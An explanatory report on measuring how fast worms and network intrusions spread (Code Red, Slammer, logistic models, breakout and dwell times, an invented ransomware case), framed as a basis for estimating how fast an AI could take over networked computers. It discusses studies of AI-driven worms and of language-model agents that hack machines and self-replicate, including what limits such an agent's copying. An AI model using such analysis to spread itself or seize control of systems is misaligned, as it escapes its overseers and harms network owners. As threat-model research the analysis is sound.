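# How fast computer worms and network intrusions spread, and what that implies for an AI attack

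## Worms, intrusions and the clocks used to time them

Measurements of how fast cyberattacks move range from minutes to days, because they time different parts of an attack. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, found that the Slammer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. The *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), a yearly survey by the security company CrowdStrike, found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine in a victim's network to a second. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on break-ins investigated by Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant, found that the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days. Using these figures to estimate how quickly an AI could take over networked computers requires knowing where each measurement begins and ends.

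### Hosts, vulnerabilities and worms

A host is a computer or other device on a network, such as a laptop, mail server, printer or router. A vulnerability is a flaw in a host's software or setup that lets an outsider make the host do something it should not. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A flaw may exist in a product for years before anyone writes an exploit for it.

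A patch is a change to installed software that corrects such a flaw. Organisations often install patches late, and *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) gives several reasons. The vendor may need weeks or months to produce the patch, or may have stopped supporting the product. The organisation may have to test the patch first, or wait until it can switch the system off. Sometimes attackers exploit a vulnerability that the defenders do not know about, which is called a zero-day attack.

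A worm is malicious software that copies itself from host to host without a person's help. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) divides a worm's work into discovery (finding hosts it can reach and what runs on them), exploitation (getting in) and replication (starting a copy of itself there). Older worms, such as WannaCry, which spread worldwide in 2017, carried a fixed set of exploits chosen in advance, so patching those flaws was enough to stop them. In a sealed test network, Guan and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to work out how to attack each target. No single patch can stop such a worm, but it needs more time per host because the model has to examine each one and try different attacks, whereas the Slammer worm only had to send one small packet.

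People can also do by hand what a worm does automatically. An intruder gains access to one host in the victim's network (initial access), then uses that host to reach others (lateral movement).

### An intrusion at an invented company

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a catalogue that sorts intruders' aims into fifteen categories, two of which come before initial access. Attackers targeting Alder Freight, a made-up haulage firm with 400 hosts, will pass through most of the fifteen.

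Those two steps take up February. A criminal group lists companies that use a certain make of remote-access gateway, the device staff use to connect from home, and rents some servers to work from. Nobody at Alder Freight has any way to detect either step.

On 3 March the gateway's maker announces a vulnerability and publishes a patch. Alder Freight's IT manager puts off the patch until the end of the month because installing it means disconnecting the dispatchers for an evening. On 10 March somebody uses the flaw in an attack for the first time, against a company in another country.

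At 09:00 on 12 March the group breaks into Alder Freight's gateway and leaves itself a way back in. At 09:10 a second group, which specialises in extortion, has access too. At 09:40 the second group makes the first lateral movement, logging in to the company's file server with a password it found on the gateway.

Over the following days, the extortionists map the network, obtain an administrator's password and take over the server that manages every staff account. By 14 March they have copied the company's contracts to their own machines. They delete the backups, and at 09:00 on 20 March they encrypt 300 of the 400 hosts. The dispatchers find a ransom note when they arrive.

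Four of the standard clocks apply to this story. Time to exploit, from the patch to the first attack anywhere, is seven days. Hand-off time is 10 minutes, breakout time is 40 minutes, and dwell time is eight days. All four describe the same attack, so a headline writer could report any of them as its speed.

### What each clock counts

Three more clocks apply to software that copies itself. Two of them time a worm's whole population of infected hosts, and the third times one AI agent making one copy.

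| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | Any moment in a worm's early growth | The number of infected hosts has doubled | How many hosts the worm started from, and how many it can reach |
| Time to saturation | Someone releases the worm | The worm has infected nearly all reachable vulnerable hosts | Writing the worm; anything it does with the hosts later |
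| Breakout time | Initial access | First lateral movement | Everything after the second host; intruders who never get that far |
| Hand-off time | One group gains initial access | A second group has access | When the second group chooses to act |
| Dwell time | Initial access | Somebody detects the intrusion | When the damage happened; intrusions that nobody detects |
| Time to exploit | Disclosure of a vulnerability, or release of its patch | First known use in an attack | Earlier use that nobody noticed; how many hosts still lack the patch |
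| Replication time | An AI agent starts on a new host | A working copy of the agent runs there | Failed attempts; whether the copy can attack in its turn |

None of the seven clocks counts an attacker's preparation before initial access, so all of them leave out what happened in February in the Alder Freight case. They also leave out most of Slammer's history. The worm used a flaw that a researcher had found in July 2002, and Microsoft had issued a patch before the flaw became public. For roughly six months before Slammer's ten minutes of spreading, anyone could have written the worm or closed the hole.

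How long a worm takes to reach a given size depends on the number of hosts it starts on as well as its doubling time. A worm that doubles every T minutes grows from N₀ hosts to N hosts in about T × log₂(N/N₀) minutes. With a doubling time of 10 minutes, it takes close to three hours to reach 100,000 hosts if it starts on one, and little more than one hour if its author releases it on 1,000 at once. A real worm that picks addresses at random would take longer because, as Moore and colleagues explain, its growth slows once many of its attempts land on hosts that are immune or already infected.

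Time to exploit depends heavily on the date it is measured from. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives an estimated mean of minus seven days, so attackers were on average using a flaw a week before its patch came out. Journalists also measure from the patch, as in Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Other analysts measure from public disclosure. In an older sample from Google Cloud, the average gap between disclosure and patch was about nine days, so the choice of starting date could shift a result by more than Kutscher's seven days. Google Cloud's analysts add that victims often don't share the date of first exploitation and that some early attacks probably went undiscovered. Both kinds of missing data make attackers look slower than they are.

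Hand-off time has the opposite fault if read as a measure of how fast an attack unfolds. Its median in 2025 was 22 seconds, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the executive edition of the same survey. That is too short to negotiate a sale. The first group now installs the second group's preferred tools during the original break-in, so the hand-off is nearly complete as soon as the break-in is. The second group can then use its access that afternoon or a month later.

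Both the start and the end of a dwell time can be unreliable. In 14 percent of the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, usually through a ransom note, so the attacker decided when the dwell time ended. At Alder Freight, the contracts had been gone for six days before the attacker revealed the intrusion. The start can also be hard to establish. Intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM backdoor, an espionage tool, lasted 393 days on average, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so investigators of such a case will probably never learn when the intruder arrived.

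Replication time is the newest of these clocks and the only one designed for AI agents. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents try to break into a test machine and install a complete language model on it, and recorded eight milestones along the way. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests, so copying the files was not enough. For chains of copies, they used a stricter test in which the copy had to launch an attack on the next machine. Success rates matter as much as times, because replication times leave out the runs that failed. The best of the openly downloadable models in the experiment produced a working copy in 33 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse the task.

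### Infected, disabled, controlled

"Taken over" can mean at least three things, and a fast figure for one of them is weak evidence about the others.

A host is infected once the attacker's code runs on it, whatever that code does. Slammer, for example, was only a scanner that sent out copies of itself. It had no malicious payload, so it stole nothing and destroyed no files.

Disablement means that the owner can no longer use the system. Slammer disabled many systems by accident, because its flood of copies choked network links and crashed equipment. Cash machines failed and airlines cancelled flights. Disablement can reach further than infection, since some of the systems that went offline were never infected and only shared a connection with a host that was. It can also hinder the attacker, as when Slammer's growth slowed because its copies had to compete with each other for bandwidth.

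An attacker controls a system when they can make it do what they want and can keep that ability. The simplest large-scale case is a botnet, which *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines as a collection of compromised computers that somebody controls across a network. MITRE lists communicating with compromised systems to control them as a separate aim from destroying or disrupting them. A controlled computer often appears to work normally. The BRICKSTORM intruders kept their access for over a year on average, largely because nothing visibly broke.

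At Alder Freight, the attackers controlled the account server for days before they disabled anything. When they encrypted the 300 hosts, they gained leverage over the owner but lost much of the use they might have had from the machines. An attacker who wanted the machines' computing power would have had good reason to leave them running.

There are also degrees between infection and control. In experiments by Guan and colleagues on a test network of 33 hosts, the worm gained administrator's rights on an average of 23.1 hosts but started a copy of itself on only 20.4. On the other two or three, it could run commands but could not spread from them. A single count of "compromised" machines would not distinguish these hosts from those running a copy of the worm.

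The question about an AI is whether it would keep control of networked systems. Slammer's ten minutes measures infection. Breakout time is closer to a measure of control, since an intruder who moves laterally is at least giving orders to the first host, but it ends when the intruder reaches the second host out of perhaps thousands. None of the times in the table measures how long an attacker takes to secure lasting control of a whole network.

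### Mean, median and record

The published figures also differ in how they summarize many attacks in one number. If five companies suffer intrusions with breakout times of 1, 12, 20, 40 and 427 minutes, the mean is 100 minutes, the median is 20 and the fastest is 1.

The median indicates how fast a typical intrusion is, since half are at least that quick. The record is the fastest time attackers have achieved, so it shows whether a company can rely on a defence that waits for a person to read an alert. The mean is the total time divided by the number of cases, and here it doesn't describe any actual intrusion. A security team that needs half an hour to cut off an infected host might feel safe after seeing a mean of 100 minutes, but it would have been too late in three cases out of five.

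Means can also mislead about trends. If the slowest of the five intruders had taken 27 minutes instead of 427, the mean would have dropped from 100 minutes to 20. This could be reported as attackers becoming five times faster, even though the three quickest times, and therefore the record of 1 minute and the median of 20, would not have changed. Records are also biased, because a firm that observes more intrusions will tend to see a lower record even if no attacker has improved.

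CrowdStrike's 29-minute breakout time is a mean and covers only criminal groups. If a few breakouts took much longer than the rest, as is usual for durations of this sort, more than half took less than 29 minutes. The 14-day dwell time is a median, which is appropriate because a handful of multi-year intrusions would dominate a mean. Mandiant found that victims noticed 41.5 percent of the 2025 intrusions within a week, while about 6 percent lasted more than a year and a few lasted more than five.

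The fastest recorded time probably deserves more weight for an AI attacker than for a human one. A human crew's best time may be due to luck or a poorly maintained network, and the crew cannot easily repeat it in a thousand places at once. Someone whose AI agent has achieved such a time once can run a thousand copies of the agent, though the time will carry over only to networks that resemble the first.

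## How a scanning worm grows: the logistic model and Code Red

Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, found victims by trying random internet addresses. This is inefficient, but it makes a worm's growth fairly easy to calculate. Less than eight hours after the outbreak stopped, Staniford (2001) fitted a one-line equation to it in *Code-Red*, a message to a security mailing list. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) named this the random constant spread model in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, and the researchers who later studied the Slammer worm also started from it.

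### From one infected host to an equation

IPv4, the addressing scheme that the worm scanned, has 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. Suppose that N of them belong to vulnerable hosts and that each infected host tries s addresses a second. Each try has a chance of N/2^32 of landing on a vulnerable host, so early in the outbreak an infected host finds

K = s · N / 2^32

victims a second. Multiplying by 3,600 gives the rate per hour. If N is 359,000, roughly the number of hosts that Code Red infected, about one address in 12,000 is a hit.

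As the worm spreads, more of its hits are wasted on hosts that it has already infected. Call the infected share of vulnerable hosts a. Only a fraction 1 − a of the hits then produce a new infection. There are aN infected hosts, each adding K(1 − a) new ones an hour, so over a short time dt the total grows by N da = aN · K(1 − a) dt. Dividing by N and dt leaves

da/dt = K · a · (1 − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes an epidemic in a finite population where anybody can infect anybody. While a is tiny, 1 − a is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/K. New infections peak at K · N/4 an hour, when half the vulnerable hosts are infected. After that, growth slows because fewer vulnerable hosts are left to infect.

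To find how long the worm takes to reach a given share, it helps to look at the odds, a/(1 − a), instead of at a itself. The odds grow exponentially at rate K through the whole outbreak, including the late part where a flattens out. With one infected host they are 1/(N − 1), and at a share f they are f/(1 − f). The time from one host to share f is therefore

t = (1/K) · [ln(N − 1) + ln(f/(1 − f))]

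For 359,000 vulnerable hosts and a target of 90 percent, the two logarithms are 12.8 and 2.2. Infecting the first half of the hosts takes 85 percent of the total time, and infecting the first 1 percent takes more than half of it, so anyone watching is likely to notice the worm late.

For a scanning worm, K is proportional to N, so ten times as many vulnerable hosts cut the doubling time to a tenth. A worm that exploits a flaw in popular software therefore spreads faster and infects more hosts. If K stayed the same, ten times as many hosts would add only 2.3/K hours, because the time depends on the logarithm of N.

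The logistic equation doesn't require scanning. K is the number of new hosts that each infected host compromises per hour at the start, so an AI-driven worm that spends minutes on each target also has a K, but the formula that calculates K from scan rate doesn't apply to it.

### What the model takes for granted

Staniford and colleagues got such a simple equation by assuming a good deal:

- N is fixed. Nobody patches a host, and nobody switches one on or off, while the worm spreads.
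- K is the same for every infected host and never changes, whatever the host's processor or connection and however crowded the network.
- Each copy picks addresses completely at random from the whole address space.
- Every host can reach every other host, so firewalls play no part.
- An infected host stays infected, and infecting it a second time has no effect.

An earlier version of Code Red, which appeared on about 12 July, had shown why a worm needs properly random addresses. It started its random number generator from the same value on every host, so all the copies worked through the same lists in the same order, and new copies mostly retried addresses that older ones had already tried. A worm like that grows linearly. When Staniford saw exponential growth on 19 July, he concluded that somebody had released a corrected version, and researchers later confirmed this by disassembling the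 new worm's code.

The equation also uses averages and ignores chance, which works well when 100,000 hosts are infected but not when only one is. If K is 1.8 per hour, a single infected host takes 33 minutes on average to infect another, but it could easily take five minutes or an hour, which would make the whole outbreak earlier or later. Rohloff and Basar stress that such worms spread randomly, so similar worms can produce outbreaks of different speeds. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, found almost no variation in 100 simulated outbreaks, with the highest and lowest curves never differing by more than 0.227 percent of the population. But their simulation began with ten infected hosts, and early on each copy hit a server at a fixed interval, which removed most of the randomness.

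### 19 July 2001

The security company eEye published the flaw in Microsoft's server on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. The corrected worm began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 computers infected in less than 14 hours.

Researchers counted the infected computers with a network telescope, a block of internet addresses that routers deliver traffic to but that no computers use. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so any traffic that arrives comes from misconfigured machines, side effects of other attacks, or scanning. The telescope at the University of California, San Diego covered one IPv4 address in 256, so a Code Red copy scanning at random would hit it about once in every 256 tries. At the worm's pace, that meant within a minute or so of infection. The same copy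 would take more than an hour and a half on average to hit a network of 65,536 addresses. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, accordingly found that the curve of detected infections from two networks of that size at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory rose later than the telescope's.

Moore, Shannon and Brown counted a host as infected once it had sent at least two connection requests to machines that did not exist. Requiring two requests excluded packets with forged sender addresses. This count is a lower bound on the number of hosts infected at any moment, since some copies of the worm had not yet hit the telescope. Over longer periods, counting addresses overstates the number of infected hosts, because many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects. Between 2 and 16 August the researchers saw two million infected addresses, but never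 more than 143,000 active in the same ten minutes. Computers that share one address are counted as a single host, which lowers the count.

Growth was exponential from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC, and the infection rate peaked at more than 2,000 hosts a minute. It is unknown how long the peak lasted, because at 16:30 a filter installed on a campus router to reduce congestion from the worm's traffic cut off the telescope's full feed. From then on, the researchers had only samples.

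The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC. Each copy checked its host's clock, and from the 20th of the month it was programmed to flood the White House website with traffic instead of infecting more hosts. Moore and Shannon thought the worm would otherwise have kept infecting hosts, but more and more slowly.

Rebooting a computer removed Code Red from memory but left the flaw open, and the worm reinfected some machines while their owners were installing the patch. To measure repair, Moore, Shannon and Brown probed 10,000 randomly chosen victims every day from 24 July. Despite heavy news coverage, the patched share rose by only 1.5 percent a day until the end of the month. On 1 August the worm began spreading again, helped by machines that had kept it active because their clocks were wrong, and it infected about 275,000 addresses by midnight. Owners then patched faster, and the patched share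 rose from 32 to 64 percent. By 14 August the share was 66 percent in the United Kingdom and 13 percent in China.

Telescopes of this kind still operate, but they monitor fewer addresses. *Through a Smaller Lens*, by Degen, Kempen and colleagues, reports that the San Diego telescope has shrunk by 34 percent in ten years and another large one, Merit's, by 96 percent. If a telescope monitors n addresses and a host sends m packets to random addresses, the chance that at least one reaches the telescope is 1 − (1 − n/2^32)^m. In 2001, a scanning host had an even chance of being seen in San Diego after about 177 packets. Today it would take about 270 there and more than 6,000 at Merit, though a worm that scanned as much as Code Red would still show up quickly.

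### Thirty-seven minutes or twenty-three

*Inside the Slammer Worm* reports a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red. Putting this figure into the formulas reveals a problem.

A doubling time of 37 minutes, or 0.617 hours, gives K = 0.693/0.617, or about 1.12 per hour. With 359,000 vulnerable hosts, this K implies a scan rate of 1.12 × 2^32/(359,000 × 3,600), or about 3.7 addresses a second per infected host. The worm would spread from one host to 90 percent of the vulnerable hosts in (12.8 + 2.2)/1.12, or about 13.3 hours.

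The agreement with "less than 14 hours" is a coincidence. The 14 hours run from the worm's release at about 10:00 to its scheduled stop at midnight, and they would have been 14 hours even if Code Red had infected every vulnerable host by late afternoon. The 37-minute curve is far too slow. It has the worm on about 1,500 hosts in total at 16:30, when the real worm was infecting more than that every minute.

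Staniford and colleagues had fitted a different value, using scans that the Chemical Abstracts Service, a publisher of chemistry databases, had logged on its network. In successive hours on the morning of 19 July, the counts were 16,819, 36,589, 116,083, 295,348 and 466,542, before they levelled off at a little over 510,000. About 13,500 of each hour's scans were background noise that was already there. If we subtract the noise and express the rest as a share of 510,000, the odds multiply by about six every hour, which corresponds to a K of about 1.8 and a doubling time of 23 minutes.

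| | Doubling every 37 minutes (K = 1.12) | Doubling every 23 minutes (K = 1.8) | Observed on 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| New infections a minute at 16:30 UTC | 28 | 2,000 | More than 2,000 |
| Highest rate of new infections a minute | 1,700 | 2,700 | Unknown, because the full feed ended at 16:30 |
| Worm reaches half of its hosts | 21:23 | 17:06 | About 17:00 |
| Worm reaches 90 percent | 23:20 | 18:20 | Scans level off by about 19:00 |

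(Both calculated columns start with one infected host at 10:00 and assume 359,000 vulnerable hosts.)

The evidence on scan rate also favours the faster figure. Zou and colleagues report that each copy ran 99 scanning threads and gave up on an unresponsive address after 21 seconds. Even if every attempt had timed out, a copy would have tried 4.7 addresses a second, so 3.7 seems too low. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* puts the rate at about six addresses a second, which is what a K of 1.8 requires. But it also gives a doubling time of about 40 minutes, which fits that rate only if about 207,000 hosts were vulnerable, and Code Red infected many more than that. Moore, Shannon and Brown observed 11 probes a second, which would imply a doubling time under 13 minutes. That is too fast, probably because they were counting packets, and a computer that gets no answer sends its connection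 request again.

A doubling time of 23 minutes is therefore the better estimate for the July outbreak. Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of 0.7 to the worm's return on 1 August, which means the number of infections doubled about once an hour. The often-quoted 37 minutes falls between these two doubling times and doesn't describe either outbreak.

### Repair and congestion

The logistic curve can only rise, but on 19 July the number of scans fell steadily from 20:00 UTC until midnight, so something was removing infected hosts or slowing them down. Zou and colleagues proposed that both were happening and built the two-factor worm model.

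They divide the N hosts into four groups. S hosts are still susceptible and I hosts are infected and scanning. R hosts were infected until somebody cleaned, patched or disconnected them, and Q hosts got protection before the worm reached them. The number of hosts ever infected is J = I + R. The model is then

dS/dt = −β · S · I − dQ/dt

dR/dt = γ · I

dQ/dt = μ · S · J

β = β₀ · (1 − I/N)^η

Here γ is the rate at which people deal with infected hosts. The term μ · S · J represents people protecting healthy hosts faster as the total number of victims grows, on the assumption that news of a worm spreads much as the worm does. The last line models congestion. The infection rate β starts at β₀ and drops as the number of scanning hosts grows, and η sets how sharply it drops. If γ, μ and η are all zero, the model reduces to the logistic equation with K = β₀ · N.

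In this model the number of scanning hosts stops growing when β · S = γ, the point at which infected hosts find new victims at the same rate as people remove infected hosts. With a K of 1.8, an infected host needed 33 minutes to find a victim. To prevent the outbreak, owners would have had to clean the average infected host within that time, but they were patching 1.5 percent of hosts a day.

The two models give different estimates of how far the worm spread. Staniford and colleagues thought it had come close to saturation, with most of the reachable servers infected hours before midnight. In the two-factor model, only about 60 percent of the susceptible machines had been infected by 19:00 UTC, and the spread slowed because machines were being repaired and routers were clogged. Zou and colleagues warn that forecasts made with the simple equation will overestimate a worm's damage.

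Their model reproduces the evening decline, which counts in its favour. The 60 percent figure is much less certain, because Zou and colleagues chose γ, μ, β₀ and η to make the curve match the data and set N at a round one million. They also point out that more than 150,000 infected hosts had gone quiet before midnight, and credit this to people's countermeasures. Moore, Shannon and Brown, whose data they used, wrote that most hosts went quiet in the last hour before midnight, so some may have stopped early because their clocks ran fast.

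The August outbreak offers some independent support for the idea that Code Red left many vulnerable hosts uninfected in July. From the fall in K, Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable systems had dropped to a little under 40 percent of July's. Yet the telescope recorded 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, 77 percent of the number infected in July. These findings can both be right if July's vulnerable population was around 700,000 or more, about twice the number infected, or if the remaining hosts scanned more slowly.

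In *Fitting a Code-Red Virus Spread Model*, Kolesnichenko, Haverkort and colleagues (2016) refitted the telescope data up to 16:20 UTC, trying populations from 500,000 to six million. They got an error as low as 0.2 percent with two million vulnerable hosts, but say they do not know whether the fitted values are correct. The early data can't settle this because early growth depends on s multiplied by N, so a large population scanned slowly produces the same early growth as a small one scanned fast. They also left open why growth slowed, but suggested one possible reason was that many victims were office desktops. Moore, Shannon and Brown had found that the number of active infections rose sharply at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell when people shut down their computers to go home.

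So the doubling time of the early phase is fairly well established, but the share of vulnerable hosts that Code Red eventually reached is uncertain. The 359,000 hosts it infected were nearly all of the vulnerable ones if Staniford and colleagues are right, but only about 18 percent if two million were vulnerable.

### Neighbours and firewalls

Code Red II, an unrelated worm that exploited the same flaw, appeared on 4 August 2001. It picked one in eight of its targets from the whole internet and the rest from addresses numerically close to its host's own. Nearby addresses often belong to the same organisation, which tends to run the same software on all its machines. A single K can't describe this worm's spread, because a copy with many vulnerable neighbours finds victims quickly until they are all infected, while a copy in a sparse range finds hardly any. Staniford and colleagues judged a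 formula for this kind of spread much harder to derive, because it would have to include how vulnerable hosts cluster.

Code Red II was also hard to measure. The San Diego telescope recorded no increase in scanning when the worm arrived, because each infected host mostly tried addresses close to its own, and no infected hosts had addresses near the telescope's. Moore, Shannon and Brown could not tell the two worms apart in their data.

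Firewalls block unrequested connections from outside, which takes the hosts behind them out of N for a worm that scans from the internet, until one copy gets inside. On 19 July, 390 of the infected addresses came from a range reserved for private networks, probably because some machines were connected to both the internet and an internal network. The telescope could not measure how far the worm spread within those internal networks. Nimda, a worm of September 2001 that also travelled by email, got through many firewalls that would have stopped a worm that only scanned. For worms like these, a K estimated from internet traffic is a poor guide to the speed of spread inside an organisation, where targets are denser and the connections between them faster.

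### Addresses too numerous to guess

The formula for K divides by the size of the address space, which IPv6, the newer addressing scheme, raises from 2^32 to 2^128. This makes random scanning hopeless. A standard IPv6 subnet, the smallest block a network operator would normally assign to one local network, has about 1.8 × 10^19 addresses (Gont and Chown, 2016, *Network Reconnaissance in IPv6 Networks*). All 359,000 Code Red hosts, working together at six addresses a second each, would have needed about 270,000 years to scan one such subnet.

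The IPv6 address space is too large for a worm to find targets by guessing, but a worm may not have to guess. Bellovin, Cheswick and Keromytis (2006), in *Worm Propagation Strategies in an IPv6 Internet*, warn against relying on that size for protection, because computers and networks keep records of other machines' addresses for ordinary purposes. Kamra, Feng and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of DNS Delays on Worm Propagation in an IPv6 Internet*, modelled a worm that looked up addresses and found that it could spread about as fast as a random scanner does in IPv4. Their result comes from analysis and simulation, so it shows that IPv6 doesn't impose a low speed limit, but it isn't a measured speed.

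A host that also has a public IPv4 address is as easy to find as it was in 2001. Many machines still scan for hosts. In April 2025, Degen and colleagues found that 37 percent of the sources they examined had sent traffic to all three of their IPv4 telescopes within an hour.

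## Worms limited only by bandwidth: Slammer and the theoretical top speed

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began infecting database servers just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It tried addresses at random, as Code Red had done eighteen months earlier, and probably infected fewer machines than Code Red, but it spread much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. That is roughly 250 times as fast as Code Red if Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, the figure usually quoted, or about 160 times as fast if it doubled every 23 minutes, which fits its July outbreak better.

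### Why Slammer did not have to wait

Code Red used TCP, a protocol in which one computer asks another for a connection and waits for an answer before sending data. Most of the addresses it tried never answered, so each copy spent most of its time waiting and tried only about six addresses a second. At 40 bytes per connection request, this took less than 2 kilobits a second, a small fraction of what a dial-up modem could carry. Moore and colleagues call such a worm latency-limited because its speed depends mainly on how long it waits for answers, and a faster connection does little to shorten that wait.

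Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, SQL Server, that a single packet could trigger. That packet contained the entire worm and was sent by UDP, a protocol that doesn't set up a connection first. The worm was 376 bytes long, or 404 with the addressing information, and Code Red was about ten times as big. An infected server sent packets to one random address after another without checking what happened to them. Slammer is called a bandwidth-limited worm because only the capacity of the server's internet connection limited how fast it could send them.

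In the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Shatters Previous Speed Records for Spreading through the Internet* (2003), Staniford estimated that an infected host with a one-megabit-a-second connection could send 300 copies of the worm each second. At 100 megabits the limit is about 30,000, though the fastest host that Moore and colleagues observed directly sent 26,000. Infected hosts across the internet averaged about 4,000 copies a second during early growth, more than 600 times Code Red's rate. But Slammer had only about a fifth as many vulnerable hosts to find, so its net advantage over Code Red should have been about 140-fold, close to the 160 above.

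A worm can spread this fast only if it is tiny. An AI agent that copies its own language model to each new host, as in the experiments by Air and colleagues, has to move gigabytes. Sending 10 gigabytes over a 100-megabit connection takes more than 13 minutes, longer than Slammer took to infect nearly every host it could reach. An AI could avoid this delay by releasing a small conventional worm, but that worm, like Slammer, could infect only hosts with the one flaw it exploited.

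### Counting scans without counting hosts

Moore and colleagues measured the outbreak by watching the traffic entering several networks of about 65,000 addresses each. A network of that size holds one IPv4 address in 65,536, so multiplying the rate at which it received the worm's packets by 65,536 gives the worldwide rate. At Slammer's peak, it would have received about 840 of these packets a second. The best record of the first minutes came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged every packet it received. Its logging failed temporarily about 2 minutes and 40 seconds after the worm began to spread, shortly before the peak. The other networks provided only samples, which were too coarse to show changes over a few seconds, but all the data sets showed a worldwide rate of more than 55 million scans a second after about three minutes.

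Researchers could reliably estimate Slammer's total scan rate but not the number of infected hosts, because the worm's author had made two mistakes in the routine that chose addresses. Each copy cycled through only some of the internet's addresses, and which ones depended partly on the host's software version. Many copies never tried any of the addresses that the researchers were watching, so the researchers could not detect those hosts. The scan rate estimate was still reliable because each copy took its starting point from the number of milliseconds since its host had booted, which varied enough that the copies together covered the address space evenly.

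Researchers recorded 74,856 distinct infected addresses in Slammer's first 30 minutes, which they treat as a lower bound. The trade magazine eWeek reported more than 200,000 infected machines, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the worm's measured growth. If 200,000 vulnerable hosts had been reachable from the internet, and each had scanned 4,000 addresses a second once infected, the number of infections would have doubled every 3.7 seconds, faster than was measured. The higher figure could still be right if it includes many machines that the worm could reach only from inside an organisation's own network.

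### From under three minutes to ten

Putting Slammer's figures into the formula for K, the number of victims that each infected host finds per unit of time early on, gives

K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.070 per second

or 4.2 victims a minute. The doubling time is ln 2/K, about 9.9 seconds. This is slightly too slow for the measured 8.5 seconds, but 88,000 vulnerable hosts would remove the difference, and a lower bound of 75,000 leaves room for them.

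The published doubling time of 8.5 seconds may really be the average time that one host took to find its next victim. The original technical report treats it as equivalent to another of its estimates, that each infected host compromised seven others a minute. Seven a minute means one victim every 8.6 seconds, but in the logistic model the infected population would double in 5.9 seconds, because the victims start infecting other hosts in the meantime. Code Red's 37 minutes may also be a time per victim, since a host that finds a victim every 37 minutes produces a doubling time of about 26 minutes, close to the 23 minutes estimated from scan counts. If both numbers are times per victim, the ratio between the doubling times is still roughly 250, because the same correction applies to each.

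| Starting assumption | Victims per host per minute | Doubling time | Unhindered time to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 scans a second, 75,000 vulnerable hosts | 4.2 | 9.9 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| Published doubling time | 4.9 | 8.5 seconds | 2.7 minutes |
| Published number of victims per minute | 7.0 | 5.9 seconds | 1.9 minutes |

(The last column assumes one infected host at the start, 75,000 vulnerable hosts, and nothing to slow the worm down.)

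A doubling time of 5.9 seconds would require about 125,000 vulnerable hosts, each scanning 4,000 addresses a second. That is also possible, so the evidence doesn't show which row is right. The difference matters little, because under any of these assumptions an unhindered worm would have infected 90 percent of its targets within little more than three minutes.

The real worm took longer because it saturated the networks it was using. If 75,000 hosts had each kept up 4,000 scans a second, the total would have been 300 million scans a second. It levelled off at around 55 million, or about 730 per host if nearly all of them were infected by then. When several infected servers share one connection, the first may fill it, so the others add no further scans. Weaver and colleagues found that links began to saturate locally in less than a minute, which is when Slammer's growth started to depart from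 the logistic curve. *Preliminary results using scale down to explore worm dynamics* describes attempts to reproduce the falling scan rate per host in simplified models. These apparently had to include both how vulnerable hosts cluster behind shared links and how those links differ in capacity.

Once newly infected hosts no longer raise the total scan rate, exponential growth ends, even if most vulnerable hosts are still uninfected. At 55 million random scans a second, the worm reaches each address once every 78 seconds on average. It therefore finds half of the remaining vulnerable hosts every 54 seconds and 90 percent of them in three minutes. Adding the three minutes Slammer took to reach full speed suggests that it had infected 90 percent of its targets after about six minutes.

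The technical report gives a more cautious estimate, that at its peak rate the worm would need a little more than ten minutes to scan 90 percent of the internet. The report doesn't explain the difference, which may reflect addresses that copies tried repeatedly and sites that had lost their connections. The familiar "90 percent within ten minutes" is best read as an upper limit on the time.

### Failures that took hours

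Besides causing flight cancellations, Slammer's traffic knocked out data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network. Routers and switches crashed because Slammer sent so many packets to so many destinations. Government Technology reported that the White House and Canadian defence officials were investigating how the attack could have affected banking and other networks that ordinary internet outages should not reach.

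Some of these failures came long after the worm had stopped finding new hosts. eWeek quoted Eric Byres, a researcher in British Columbia, as saying that large numbers of cash machines and shop payment terminals in Vancouver stopped working for a couple of hours from 11 a.m. on Saturday. By then Slammer had been loose for more than 13 hours. The NRC (2003), the US nuclear regulator, described a longer delay at the Davis-Besse power plant in Ohio. Computers on the site's network slowed during the morning, and by 4:50 p.m., about 16 hours after the outbreak began, a display of the plant's safety readings had become unavailable. It stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The reactor was already shut down, and the NRC said in a press release that September that the disrupted systems did not affect safe operation.

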